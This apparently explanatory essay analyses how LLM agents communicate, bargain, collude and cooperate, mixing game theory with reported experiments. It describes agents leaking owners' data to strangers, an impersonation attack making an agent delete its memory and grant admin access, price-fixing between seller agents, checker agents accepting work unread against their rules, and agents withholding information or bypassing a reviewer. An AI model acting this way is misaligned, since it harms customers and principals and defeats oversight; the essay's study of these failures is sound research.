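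The equilibrium assumes that both sides reason perfectly about each other. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports that people in laboratory experiments do convey less information when their preferences diverge. It also reports that Condorelli and Furlan (2024) found the same tendency in simulated agents that learned by trial and error. An LLM hasn't learned to communicate by playing this game, so it might be more honest than the theory predicts, or more gullible. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) defines credulity as trusting a message too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and describes an ongoing debate over whether LLMs share such human biases.

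How much a biased sender can convey also depends on the subject. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which product is better because it doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. But if the seller earns even slightly more on one product, it has a reason to recommend that one every time.

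A company can often avoid the problem by asking for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. If the dealer can supply independent test results for each laptop, its agent may withhold the bad results, but the company can treat a missing result as a warning.

### Bargaining when both limits are private

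In the laptop sale so far, the company's limit was $1,000 and the dealer's break-even price was $800. Now suppose each agent knows only its own figure and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between $600 and $1,200. If both revealed their figures, they could trade whenever the company's was higher. But the dealer's agent has a reason to overstate its figure, and the company's agent has a reason to understate its own.

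In a split-the-difference auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price in secret, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in one equilibrium a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value w offers 2w/3 + 1/12. They then trade only when w − v is at least 1/4.

Here, that means a gap of at least $150. A dealer that breaks even at $800 asks for $883, the company offers $917, and they trade at $900. If the dealer instead breaks even at $900, it asks for $950 and the sale fails, although the two firms together would have gained $100 per laptop.

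Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate how much such failures cost. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, the gains from trade are 1/6 when every worthwhile trade happens and 9/64 when trade requires a gap of at least 1/4. The auction captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains, or $84 of an average $100 per laptop. A price fixed in advance at $900, which each side can only accept or refuse, captures 75 per cent, but neither side can gain by bluffing.

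Better rules can't recover the missing 16 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that whenever two traders' possible values overlap, no set of rules can meet all these conditions:

- the traders make every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- each trader does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too;
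- neither trader expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

The proof assumes that the values are independent and can fall anywhere in their ranges. The second condition covers every bargaining procedure, because any procedure with an equilibrium can be replaced by one in which both sides report their values and the procedure then acts for them as they would have acted in the original, so neither has a reason to lie.

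*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that each side must get enough from the deal to make bluffing unattractive, but the gains from trade are too small to give both sides that much. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to add 1/6 on average to cover the shortfall, an amount equal to the average total gains from trade. They also prove that no unsubsidised procedure with voluntary participation yields higher average gains than the split-the-difference auction does in the equilibrium above.

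A failed sale of this kind is a conflict that more capable agents would not avoid, because it can happen even when both agents bargain perfectly. Kang and Vondrák note that the losses vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

Inside a team, the designer can order truthful reports. Suppose one department of the company has spare laptops and another wants them. If both departments' agents aim to maximise the company's total benefit, each can truthfully report how much its department values the laptops, and the laptops move whenever the second department values them more. The order works because neither agent could gain by disobeying it. If the company scores each agent on its own department's budget, both have a reason to bluff again. Even then, an owner can order its agents to take part, which is impossible between independent firms. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work showing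 that selfish traders can make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy if they can't withdraw when they expect to lose.

### Liars and lone experts

LLM agents have to judge messages without a numerical measure of the sender's bias. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could work out that a source was lying. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts that each observed part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

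The listener could still catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. If two scouts disagree about the speed of a route, either could be wrong, but if a third agrees with one of them, the other becomes suspect. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that averages all reports and with one that discards a scout's reports once two others contradict it.

The models chose worse routes as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better. The scout's lies were fairly easy to catch, though, because it lied at a fixed rate. A strategic sender could build up a good record with accurate reports about minor matters and save its lies for the most important decision.

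In a second experiment, the danger was too little trust. Anthropic gave groups of four agents "hidden profile" tasks, in which they discussed two options in, for example, a hiring or property decision, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent alone knew some of the decisive facts.

Suppose four agents choose between two dealers. All of them know the same two advantages of dealer A, and each also knows a different advantage of dealer B. Without discussion, they would all vote for A because each knows more advantages of A than of B. If they pooled what they knew, they would count two advantages for A and four for B.

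Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time, so the task wasn't hard. Pynadath and Tambe proved that a group whose members share a goal and can talk freely can match a single agent. These groups met both conditions, so their shortfall is miscoordination. Anthropic compares it to human groups, where people often don't mention what only they know or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

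Telling agents to be more suspicious, or more trusting, can't fix both problems. In each experiment, the listener has to judge a report that conflicts with the rest of the evidence. In the scout test, that report is usually a lie, but in the hidden-profile test, it may be the fact that decides the question. Suppose such reports are true in a fraction h of cases, and a listener believes each with probability t. The listener is right with probability ht + (1 − h)(1 − t). If h is 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever t is, because any accuracy the listener gains on true reports by trusting more is lost on false ones.

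A listener can do better only by believing some lone reports and not others, and the sender's objective is one of the best grounds for deciding which to believe. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that it does more than apply one general level of trust. Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested know in the abstract that sources have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but are not disposed to act on that knowledge unprompted. Agents also don't yet have equivalents of the institutions that make trust conditional among people, such as reputations that liars can lose, and courts that discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness.

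### Keeping a principal's secrets

The hidden-profile groups would have done better if every agent had told the others everything. In the laptop sale, if the company's agent did the same, the dealer's agent could raise its price from $900 to $999, costing the company $19,800, nearly all of its gain.

The negotiating subagent is the weak point because it needs the team's information to bargain well and also writes to the dealer. The agents in Project Deal were in a similar position, since they haggled knowing what prices their owners wanted. The company could withhold its $1,000 limit, authorise the subagent to pay up to $920, and require the orchestrator's approval for anything higher. The subagent then can't leak the limit, but it may lose a good offer while it waits for approval.

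Instructions to be discreet are a weaker safeguard, as *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found in a two-week trial. The agents had their own email accounts, memory files and access to a computer's command line. Most ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and both models now have successors. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on Discord, a chat platform. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

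The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed to sort out some lost emails. Ash gave him a list of 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a social security number that appeared in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. Jarvis decided based on how the request was worded, even though the harm came from a stranger getting the number.

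Agents can also lose track of who can see a message. One agent, Ash, promised in a public channel to reply to someone "silently via email only". The promise revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was.

Shapira and colleagues argue that these agents don't reliably know whom they serve or what they owe to everyone else. An LLM receives instructions and information as one stream of text, so a system prompt can name the owner but can't prove that a message came from them. When a researcher changed his Discord display name to match Ash's owner's, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange, and the researcher got Ash to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

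The trial was a search for weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often agents leak data. The data was also obtained by humans rather than by other agents. But an agent working for a rival could send the same requests, and the recipient would have just as much trouble telling who was entitled to an answer.

### When a teammate works for someone else

Sharing a goal gives agents in a team reason to believe one another, unless an outsider gains control of one of them. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher then edited the document to add invented holidays with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and emailed one of them to do so. Ash also removed people from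 the server when the document listed them as banned.

Ash still had the same name, the same accounts and the same goal from its owner. But some of its messages now served the researcher's purposes, so the other agents had to treat them as they would a counterpart's. A compromised teammate is worse than a counterpart in one respect. A company knows roughly what a dealer wants and can discount its claims accordingly, but it may not know that a teammate is compromised, let alone what the attacker wants.

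Even a small chance of compromise can make some messages untrustworthy. Suppose a subagent reports that the dealer has changed its bank account and that the company should send the payment to the new one. Suppose also that dealers change accounts in 1 order out of 100, and that honest subagents report every change. In 1 order out of 100, an attacker controls the subagent and uses it to send a false notice. Over 10,000 orders, the company would get 99 true notices and 100 false ones, so about half of the notices would be fraudulent even though 99 per cent of the subagents are honest.

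The company can settle the matter by calling the dealer on a number it already had. Asking another agent helps only if that agent has an independent source. When a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both rightly rejected the story. But they checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as further support.

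At other times, communication between these two agents did protect them. After Mira moved a file at a researcher's request, Doug, who had refused the same request, warned Mira that it was an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted the warning and agreed to refuse such requests in future. Because they shared an owner, Doug had no reason to raise a false alarm. If an attacker had controlled Doug, though, a similar message could have led Mira to refuse a legitimate user.

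An agent can also spread an outsider's message without lying. Ash sent Jarvis the link to the constitution without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence a second agent. The same thing can happen in the laptop purchase even if nobody has compromised the team. The negotiating subagent might report that only 50 machines are left at the current price. The subagent may be honest, but the claim comes from the dealer, who wants the company to hurry. If the summary that reaches the orchestrator leaves out the source, the orchestrator will trust the dealer's claim as if it were a teammate's.

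An orchestrator could treat every message as if it came from a counterpart, but it would then lose much of what its subagents know, as the hidden-profile groups did. It makes more sense to check a message more carefully when an attacker could gain more by faking it. A false bank notice could divert the payment for 200 laptops, so a phone call to confirm it is worth the trouble. A thief would gain little by faking a subagent's report that one model weighs 1.4 kilograms, so the orchestrator can usually believe it.

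## When is cooperation itself the failure?

The company gains when its own agents can rely on one another, but it loses when its suppliers' agents can. Suppose it asks three dealers to quote for the 200 laptops, and each dealer breaks even at $800 per laptop. If the dealers' sales agents can't rely on one another, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls towards $800. If they can rely on one another to hold out for $1,000, the company pays $40,000 more than it would at $800.

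If the three dealers were branches of one chain, the chain would expect its agents to quote the same price, and an agent that undercut the others would be making a mistake. The agents behave identically in both cases, but only the separate dealers collude, because the company relies on them to set their prices independently.

### Who needs the agents to be independent?

Customers need sellers to set prices independently because competition keeps prices down. The organiser of a sealed-bid auction also needs bidders to act independently, and usually forbids them to compare bids. A principal that has one agent check another's work needs the checker to reach its own verdict. In the ten-step laptop purchase, checking raised the success rate from about 60 to about 90 per cent. If the agents start approving one another's work without reading it, that gain disappears, although the records still show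 ten completed checks.

The agents in the checking case can all serve one principal, so collusion doesn't require a market. It can also involve only part of a team. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing cooperative systems, looks for a subset of agents that coordinate on a hidden objective and measures how much they harm the team's original objective. It checks for collusion in actions as well as messages, because agents may discuss a scheme without carrying it out.

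### How a high price can hold without an agreement

Suppose n dealers quote for 200 laptops every month. The company buys from the cheapest and splits the order equally if they tie. If all of them quote $1,000, they make a combined profit of $40,000 a month, or $40,000/n each. A dealer that quotes $999 wins the whole order and makes almost $40,000 that month. But if the others respond by quoting $800 from then on, that dealer makes no profit in any later month.

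Let δ be the value a dealer places on next month's profit relative to this month's. With n dealers, holding the price is worth (40,000/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 40,000/(n(1 − δ)) to each, and undercutting is worth about 40,000. Holding is at least as good when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, a threshold of 0.5 for two dealers and 0.875 for eight.

Most firms are patient enough. A dealer that values profit a year from now at 90 per cent of profit today has a monthly δ of about 0.99, which would let more than a hundred dealers hold the price. How quickly the others notice a cut matters more. If they take k months to respond, the undercutter wins k whole orders first, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With eight dealers and δ = 0.9, the high price holds if the others respond after one month but not if they take two.

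Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Each dealer can separately set its agent to quote $1,000 until any agent quotes less, and $800 afterwards. The agents only need to see one another's past prices. An agent may also learn by trial and error that its profits fall after it cuts prices, and so stop cutting them, even if neither it nor its owner plans to form a cartel.

The $40,000 cancels out of the calculation, so the same level of patience is enough to sustain any price between $800 and $1,000. Quoting $800 every month is also an equilibrium. The theory shows which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one the agents will reach, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

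### What LLM sellers do

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a machine. Their products were imperfect substitutes, so a firm that charged slightly more kept some of its customers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

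Charging that higher price would be the best joint policy if the two agents were a team. A developer who scored the pair on total profit would therefore count it as a success, even though a competition authority would want to prevent it.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, and the agents charged more than the competitive price under both. With the first version, which included an instruction not to undermine profitability, the pair's profits came close to the maximum. With the second, which included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, prices averaged 1.69.

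The threat of retaliation explains part of this. The agents wrote plans for their own later use, and nearly all the sentences about price wars were about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues reset a run and inserted such a sentence into an agent's plans, the agent set a higher price than it had originally. The agents also tended to lower their prices for several rounds after a rival cut its price.

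The result has held up with a newer model but not with every model. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the single owner's. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version again produced higher prices than the second. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs under the first version and 29 per cent under the second, where the average price was below that level. Garra therefore replicated the effect of the wording, but not the finding that prices are too high under either wording.

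*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers in a similar market, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and instructed to be patient. The table compares its results with the patience that the laptop calculation requires.

| Sellers | Patience required, 1 − 1/n | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
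| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

The laptop formula assumes identical products, so it applies only roughly to this market. The competitive level also depends on the number of sellers, so the rise from 22 to 36 per cent may not mean that three sellers cooperate better than two. But impatience is unlikely to explain the collapse at five sellers, since 0.80 is still a modest requirement. Keppo and colleagues found that larger groups took longer to converge and were less stable, so the difficulty seems to be settling on a high price without talking.

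Anthropic found that Claude agents can coordinate prices when they can talk to each other. Three to eight agents played a pricing game in which they all paid the same wholesale price and each maximised its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent had already offered to coordinate which part of the market each would serve, saying that a price war would cost everyone their margins.

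Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competing sellers with the same costs and the same product would also end up at the same price, just above wholesale. How high the prices were would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

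How a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues tested agents that sold identical products. The agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round. They moved towards the competitive price when they instead received a summary of past results and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 rounds. This fits the condition that sellers must notice and answer a price cut quickly, although the two set-ups differed in several ways.

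### Does price-matching count as collusion?

In some cases, cooperation is uncontroversially the failure. In one simulated auction in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a Grok 4 agent devised a rota for the sellers, directed their asking prices and told one to sit out. *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reports that competing agents took up secret tools for collusion even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others.

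Researchers disagree about whether cases without a secret or an agreement count as collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party", which excludes agents that merely watch a public price board. Fish and colleagues use a much broader definition, which includes learning algorithms that produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications.

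The main argument for a broad definition is that customers pay the same high price however the sellers arrived at it. Keppo and colleagues add that authorities should judge conduct, because nobody can reliably read an LLM's reasoning and authorities can't verify what executives were thinking either. A definition that required intent would also miss sellers who reach high prices unintentionally. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to form a cartel, is assured that it would not, and then uses it to set prices, which turn out to be too high.

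But a definition based on prices alone includes behavior that is hard to call cooperation. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, two copies of a standard learning algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits and did not use the other's price. Some of the GPT-4 agents charged even more than a single owner of both firms would have, which reduces the sellers' profits as well as harming customers, so part of what looks like a cartel may just be bad pricing.

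Colluding sellers do not always charge the same price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them, which a customer who looked only for identical prices would miss.

A better test is whether the high price depends on how the agents respond to one another. If one seller cuts its price and the others carry on as before, they are failing to compete, and a better seller can take their customers. If the others retaliate until the cut is unprofitable, their retaliation keeps the price high, and customers are as badly off as if the sellers had signed an agreement. In a safety analysis, this second kind of matching belongs under collusion. Whether it is also illegal may depend on whether there was an agreement.

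### Two agents that stop checking each other

The most striking recent result, from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, September 2026), involves checkers instead of sellers. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses that paper's environment and describes how it works.

Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete their own task, such as looking for a bug in code, and then judge each other's work. They may accept it only if they have received the complete log of how the other agent did it. A log runs to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only five messages each of up to 200 characters. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule requires them to reject the work.

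After each episode, both agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matched the true quality of the work. They remember earlier episodes and write private notes for later ones. An episode counts as collusive if both accept.

Across ten models, 93.6 per cent of the ten-episode sequences contained at least one collusive episode. The rate per episode was lower, with both agents accepting in 66 per cent of episodes overall, according to a Polish press report, Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*. Rates also varied widely between models. In the ten sequences Luo and colleagues examined, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent of episodes and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, in 82 per cent.

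How the agents reached this point varied by model. Rzeczpospolita reports that agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 per cent of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically accepted first and earned points for it, and the other then followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided to ignore the rule without discussing it with each other.

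### Collusion or a badly designed reward?

The scoring gave the agents a strong reason to break the rule. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model that Luo and colleagues studied was right about 87 per cent of the time, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule learned after most episodes that its verdict was wrong.

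Accepting earns an agent this many points whatever the other agent does, so these agents don't need one another the way the dealers in the laptop example do. A dealer that holds out alone for $1,000 sells nothing. A single inspector with the same rule and the same points would also have a reason to approve everything unread.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reran the game with three models and found strong evidence that the game's design caused the collusion. Pairs that received no points never colluded. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that complete logs could get through, agents that had been colluding began to read the logs, and they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

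But the reward doesn't fully excuse the collusion, because the instructions told the agents to maximise it "while complying with the current verdict policy". The agents also kept breaking the rule after Cahyono told them the points had stopped. Both agents still accepted in 56 per cent of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 97 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cahyono therefore regards the start of the collusion as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and its persistence as the real problem.

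Persistence doesn't show that the agents had an agreement, however. When Cahyono stopped awarding points and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the remaining agent still accepted work without reading it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the fresh copy never did. Most of the habit evidently belonged to the individual agent rather than the pair.

"Collusion" and "bad reward" are compatible descriptions, since the first identifies the harm and the second its main cause. The principal wanted two independent checks and got none, whether the agents negotiated this outcome or drifted into it separately. Unlike in the dealers' case, the principal who suffers the harm also sets the reward and can change it. The laptop company suffers the harm from the dealers' agents but can't change what the dealers reward, and the dealers don't want to change it because they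 asked for high profits.

Even a principal with full control can find the reward hard to fix. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Luo and colleagues show that accepting work unread still earns more on average than rejecting it unread unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the work is correct. That threshold is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so the penalty has to be harsher when the agents are more competent.

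Luo and colleagues instead trained a model by scoring each verdict on the evidence behind it. Accepting without the log lost a point, rejecting without it scored zero, and only a correct verdict based on the log earned a point. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65 per cent to 1 per cent, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. During play, the agents still saw the original points and learned after most rejections that they had been "wrong". A bad reward therefore doesn't make collusion inevitable. The test covered only ten new task sequences in the same environment, so it is weak evidence about whether similar training would stop agents from fixing prices.

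### Remedies that help in one setting and harm in the other

Many of the measures that would help a disorganised team also make it easier for sellers to collude.

| Change | Where agents should cooperate | Where agents should act independently |
|---|---|---|
| A private channel | They can pool facts that only one of them knows | They can agree on a price |
| A common convention | They avoid plans that clash | They can settle on the same price without talking |
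| Copies of one model | They tend to make matching choices | They tend to make matching choices, and a checker misses what the worker missed |
| A shared record of actions | They can spot duplicated work | They can spot and punish a price cut |
| More agents | They have more work to coordinate | They find it harder to hold a high price |

After its agents flooded a job queue with millions of requests, Anthropic suggested a central forum where agents could agree on common practices. But in the pricing game, agents used a private channel to agree on price floors. Anthropic acknowledges that a forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives. It would also depend on whether anyone needs those agents to compete. The agents in the queue had private objectives, as sellers do, but nobody benefited from their rivalry.

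Conversely, a measure that helps in a market can harm a team. Garra tested three ways to lower prices: a warning in the instructions, a charge based on the damages a firm could expect to pay, and an additional seller that set prices at random. The random seller helped most and the warning least, but in a team, an agent that acted at random would be a fault.

Making agents different from one another can also reduce collusion in markets, although it would disrupt a team, but only some differences work. Keppo and colleagues found that two similar LLM agents set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. Prices were 2 to 8 per cent above that level when an LLM agent faced a simpler learning algorithm, and 7 per cent above it when one agent had less data about its rival's prices. But pairing a large model with a smaller one still produced prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, because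 the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Replacing one checker with a different model is no more reliable. When Cahyono did this and kept awarding points, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Removing the agents' memories worked better. Once the points had stopped, a complete wipe ended the collusion every time. Deleting only part of the memory usually failed. Luo and colleagues object that agents need their memories to be useful on long projects, so this remedy also makes the team less effective.

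Communication between agents that should be independent is not always dangerous. The checkers colluded when they could send too little information, and stopped when they could send the full log. A checker can examine all of another agent's evidence and still reach its own verdict. Similarly, an auditor needs a firm's accounts but should not negotiate the conclusion with its managers. Sellers have much less reason to discuss their prices with one another than checkers have to share evidence.

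The laptop company can apply this to its own side by giving the checking agent the full record of a purchase, and by having someone other than the worker decide what counts as a pass. It can also refuse to show the dealers one another's quotes, but it can't close a channel between agents it doesn't run. Even a developer that runs all the agents may fail to isolate them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used a software package repository to post messages to one another.

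## When do agents stop acting on the goals they were given?

OpenAI gave each of those agents a separate task and never asked them to help one another. The definitions used so far classify agents by the goals their principals assign, so these agents had private objectives, even though many of them worked as a team. A critic can object that safety depends on what agents do, and that their behavior may reveal goals quite different from the assigned ones. If the company's buying subagents hide sales leads from one another, it hardly helps that the company told them to work for the same total.

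Researchers reported in 2026 that agents may act like rivals even when they are given a shared goal, and like teammates even when their goals are separate.

### Teammates that withhold free help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents running the same model played 20 rounds of a game with 100 pieces of information, and each agent started with a different set of pieces. Every agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four particular pieces and earned $10,000. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send pieces as often as they liked, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent. The instructions told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

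The best policy is simply to request the missing pieces, send any piece that another agent requests, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 79 per cent of that number. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50 per cent.

Some agents, like the two buying subagents, give another agent's payoff a weight w. If such an agent can raise the other's payoff by b without lowering its own, helping is worth wb to it. The agent should help whenever w is above zero, and its instructions here set w at 1. A purely selfish agent, with w = 0, would be indifferent. Only an agent with a negative w, which gains when the others do badly, would have a reason to refuse.

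Agents may score low because they played badly rather than because they refused, so Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the useful requests, and the agents only decided whether to answer them. In another, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to make the requests and submit the tasks.

They also tried two remedies in the normal game: a written protocol that spelled out the best policy, and a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece an agent shared. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

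| Model | Normal game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests | Written protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
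| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |

The first three models did very well when software answered requests for them, which shows they could request pieces and submit tasks. They did very badly when they only had to answer requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in contrast, shared pieces readily but made poor use of its chances to request them.

However, when software took over the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50 to 17 per cent, although it had answered about 95 per cent of requests in the normal game. Better requests should not hurt a group whose willingness to share stays the same, so the automated version evidently changed o3-mini's behaviour, perhaps by sending it too many requests at once. The 17 per cent score therefore can't be a fixed measure of unwillingness to share.

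The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting, and found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called information it held "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Partial withholding does a lot of damage when a task needs four pieces of information. If each request has a 60 per cent chance of an answer, which was o3's average rate, all four pieces arrive in the first round only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴).

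These notes don't show that o3 wanted the others to fail. An agent may hoard information for the sake of its own tasks if it expects to get information only by trading for it. That would be selfishness combined with a false belief about the game, though the belief could partly come true when ten copies of the same model share it. Yadav and colleagues also caution that such notes may be rationalisations of an agent's choice rather than its cause.

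The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, whereas the protocol raised it by about 80 per cent. But GPT-5-mini, which also looked unwilling to share, gained more from the protocol, so it probably withheld some information because it hadn't worked out what "cooperate" required. o3's increase under the bonus doesn't show that it adopted the group's goal, because the bonus gave each agent a private reason to share.

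All eight models date from 2025 and have successors. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance in the game (r = 0.16), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The study does show that a capable model can fail to act on a shared goal in a game where doing so is easy and carries no penalty.

### Unrequested favours

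Newer models have shown the opposite tendency. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in the same codebase. Each earned points only for its own task and could edit only its own files. To change one of Bob's files, Alice had to ask a reviewer, which approved only changes that would not harm other teams.

The reviewer was available for only the first two of the twelve tasks in each run. After that, Alice could almost never complete its task unless Bob made the change for it. Bob earned nothing by doing so, and it couldn't expect a favour in return because its own tasks never required Alice's files.

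Bob made the change anyway in 47 per cent of tasks, and did at least one such favour in 59 per cent of runs. In about half of these favours, Bob was responding to a request that Alice had addressed only to the reviewer. In a second benchmark, which used real open-source projects, agents did favours in 95 per cent of runs. The rates depended heavily on the model and the setting. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours in about 29 per cent of tasks in the first benchmark and 89 per cent in the second.

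The favours skipped a review, which could harm other teams. In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service that belonged to an absent team. Favours on those tasks harmed that team 44 per cent of the time, although a safe change was always available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always found the safe change, but the other three models often did not.

Bob may not have abandoned its assigned goal. It had permission to edit its own files, and helping Alice did not interfere with its own task as long as it had time to spare. The instructions required requests for other agents' files to go to the reviewer, but did not forbid Bob from helping with a colleague's problem. Bob may have followed a general habit of helping where its instructions gave no guidance.

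Choudhury and colleagues tried several changes with GPT-6 Luna to find out which rules would stop the favours. The last three rows of the table come from runs in which every task contained a trap, so they have a different starting point.

| Change | Tasks with a favour, before and after | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 86% → 61% | 45% → 44% |
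| Agents may edit only what their own task needs | 86% → 0% | 45% → no favours |
| No shared message channel | 86% → 20% | 45% → 33% |
| A penalty for harmful favours | 77.5% → 70.5% | 44% → 24% |
| An error report that lists recently edited files | 77.5% → 82.5% | 44% → 25.5% |
| An error report that identifies the harmful change | 77.5% → 87% | 44% → 21% |

The rule about requests failed because it restricted the wrong agent. Alice stopped asking Bob directly, but Bob could still read the requests to the reviewer and act on them. The rule about editing restricted Bob and ended the favours, but it also left Alice unable to finish while the reviewer was away. A principal that cares about review should accept this, since the task ought to be blocked when the reviewer is missing.

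A penalty or an error report made the favours safer but did not eliminate them, so these measures are useful only to a principal that wants agents to help one another outside the normal workflow. They do not guarantee safety, because more than a fifth of the favours on trap tasks still caused harm.
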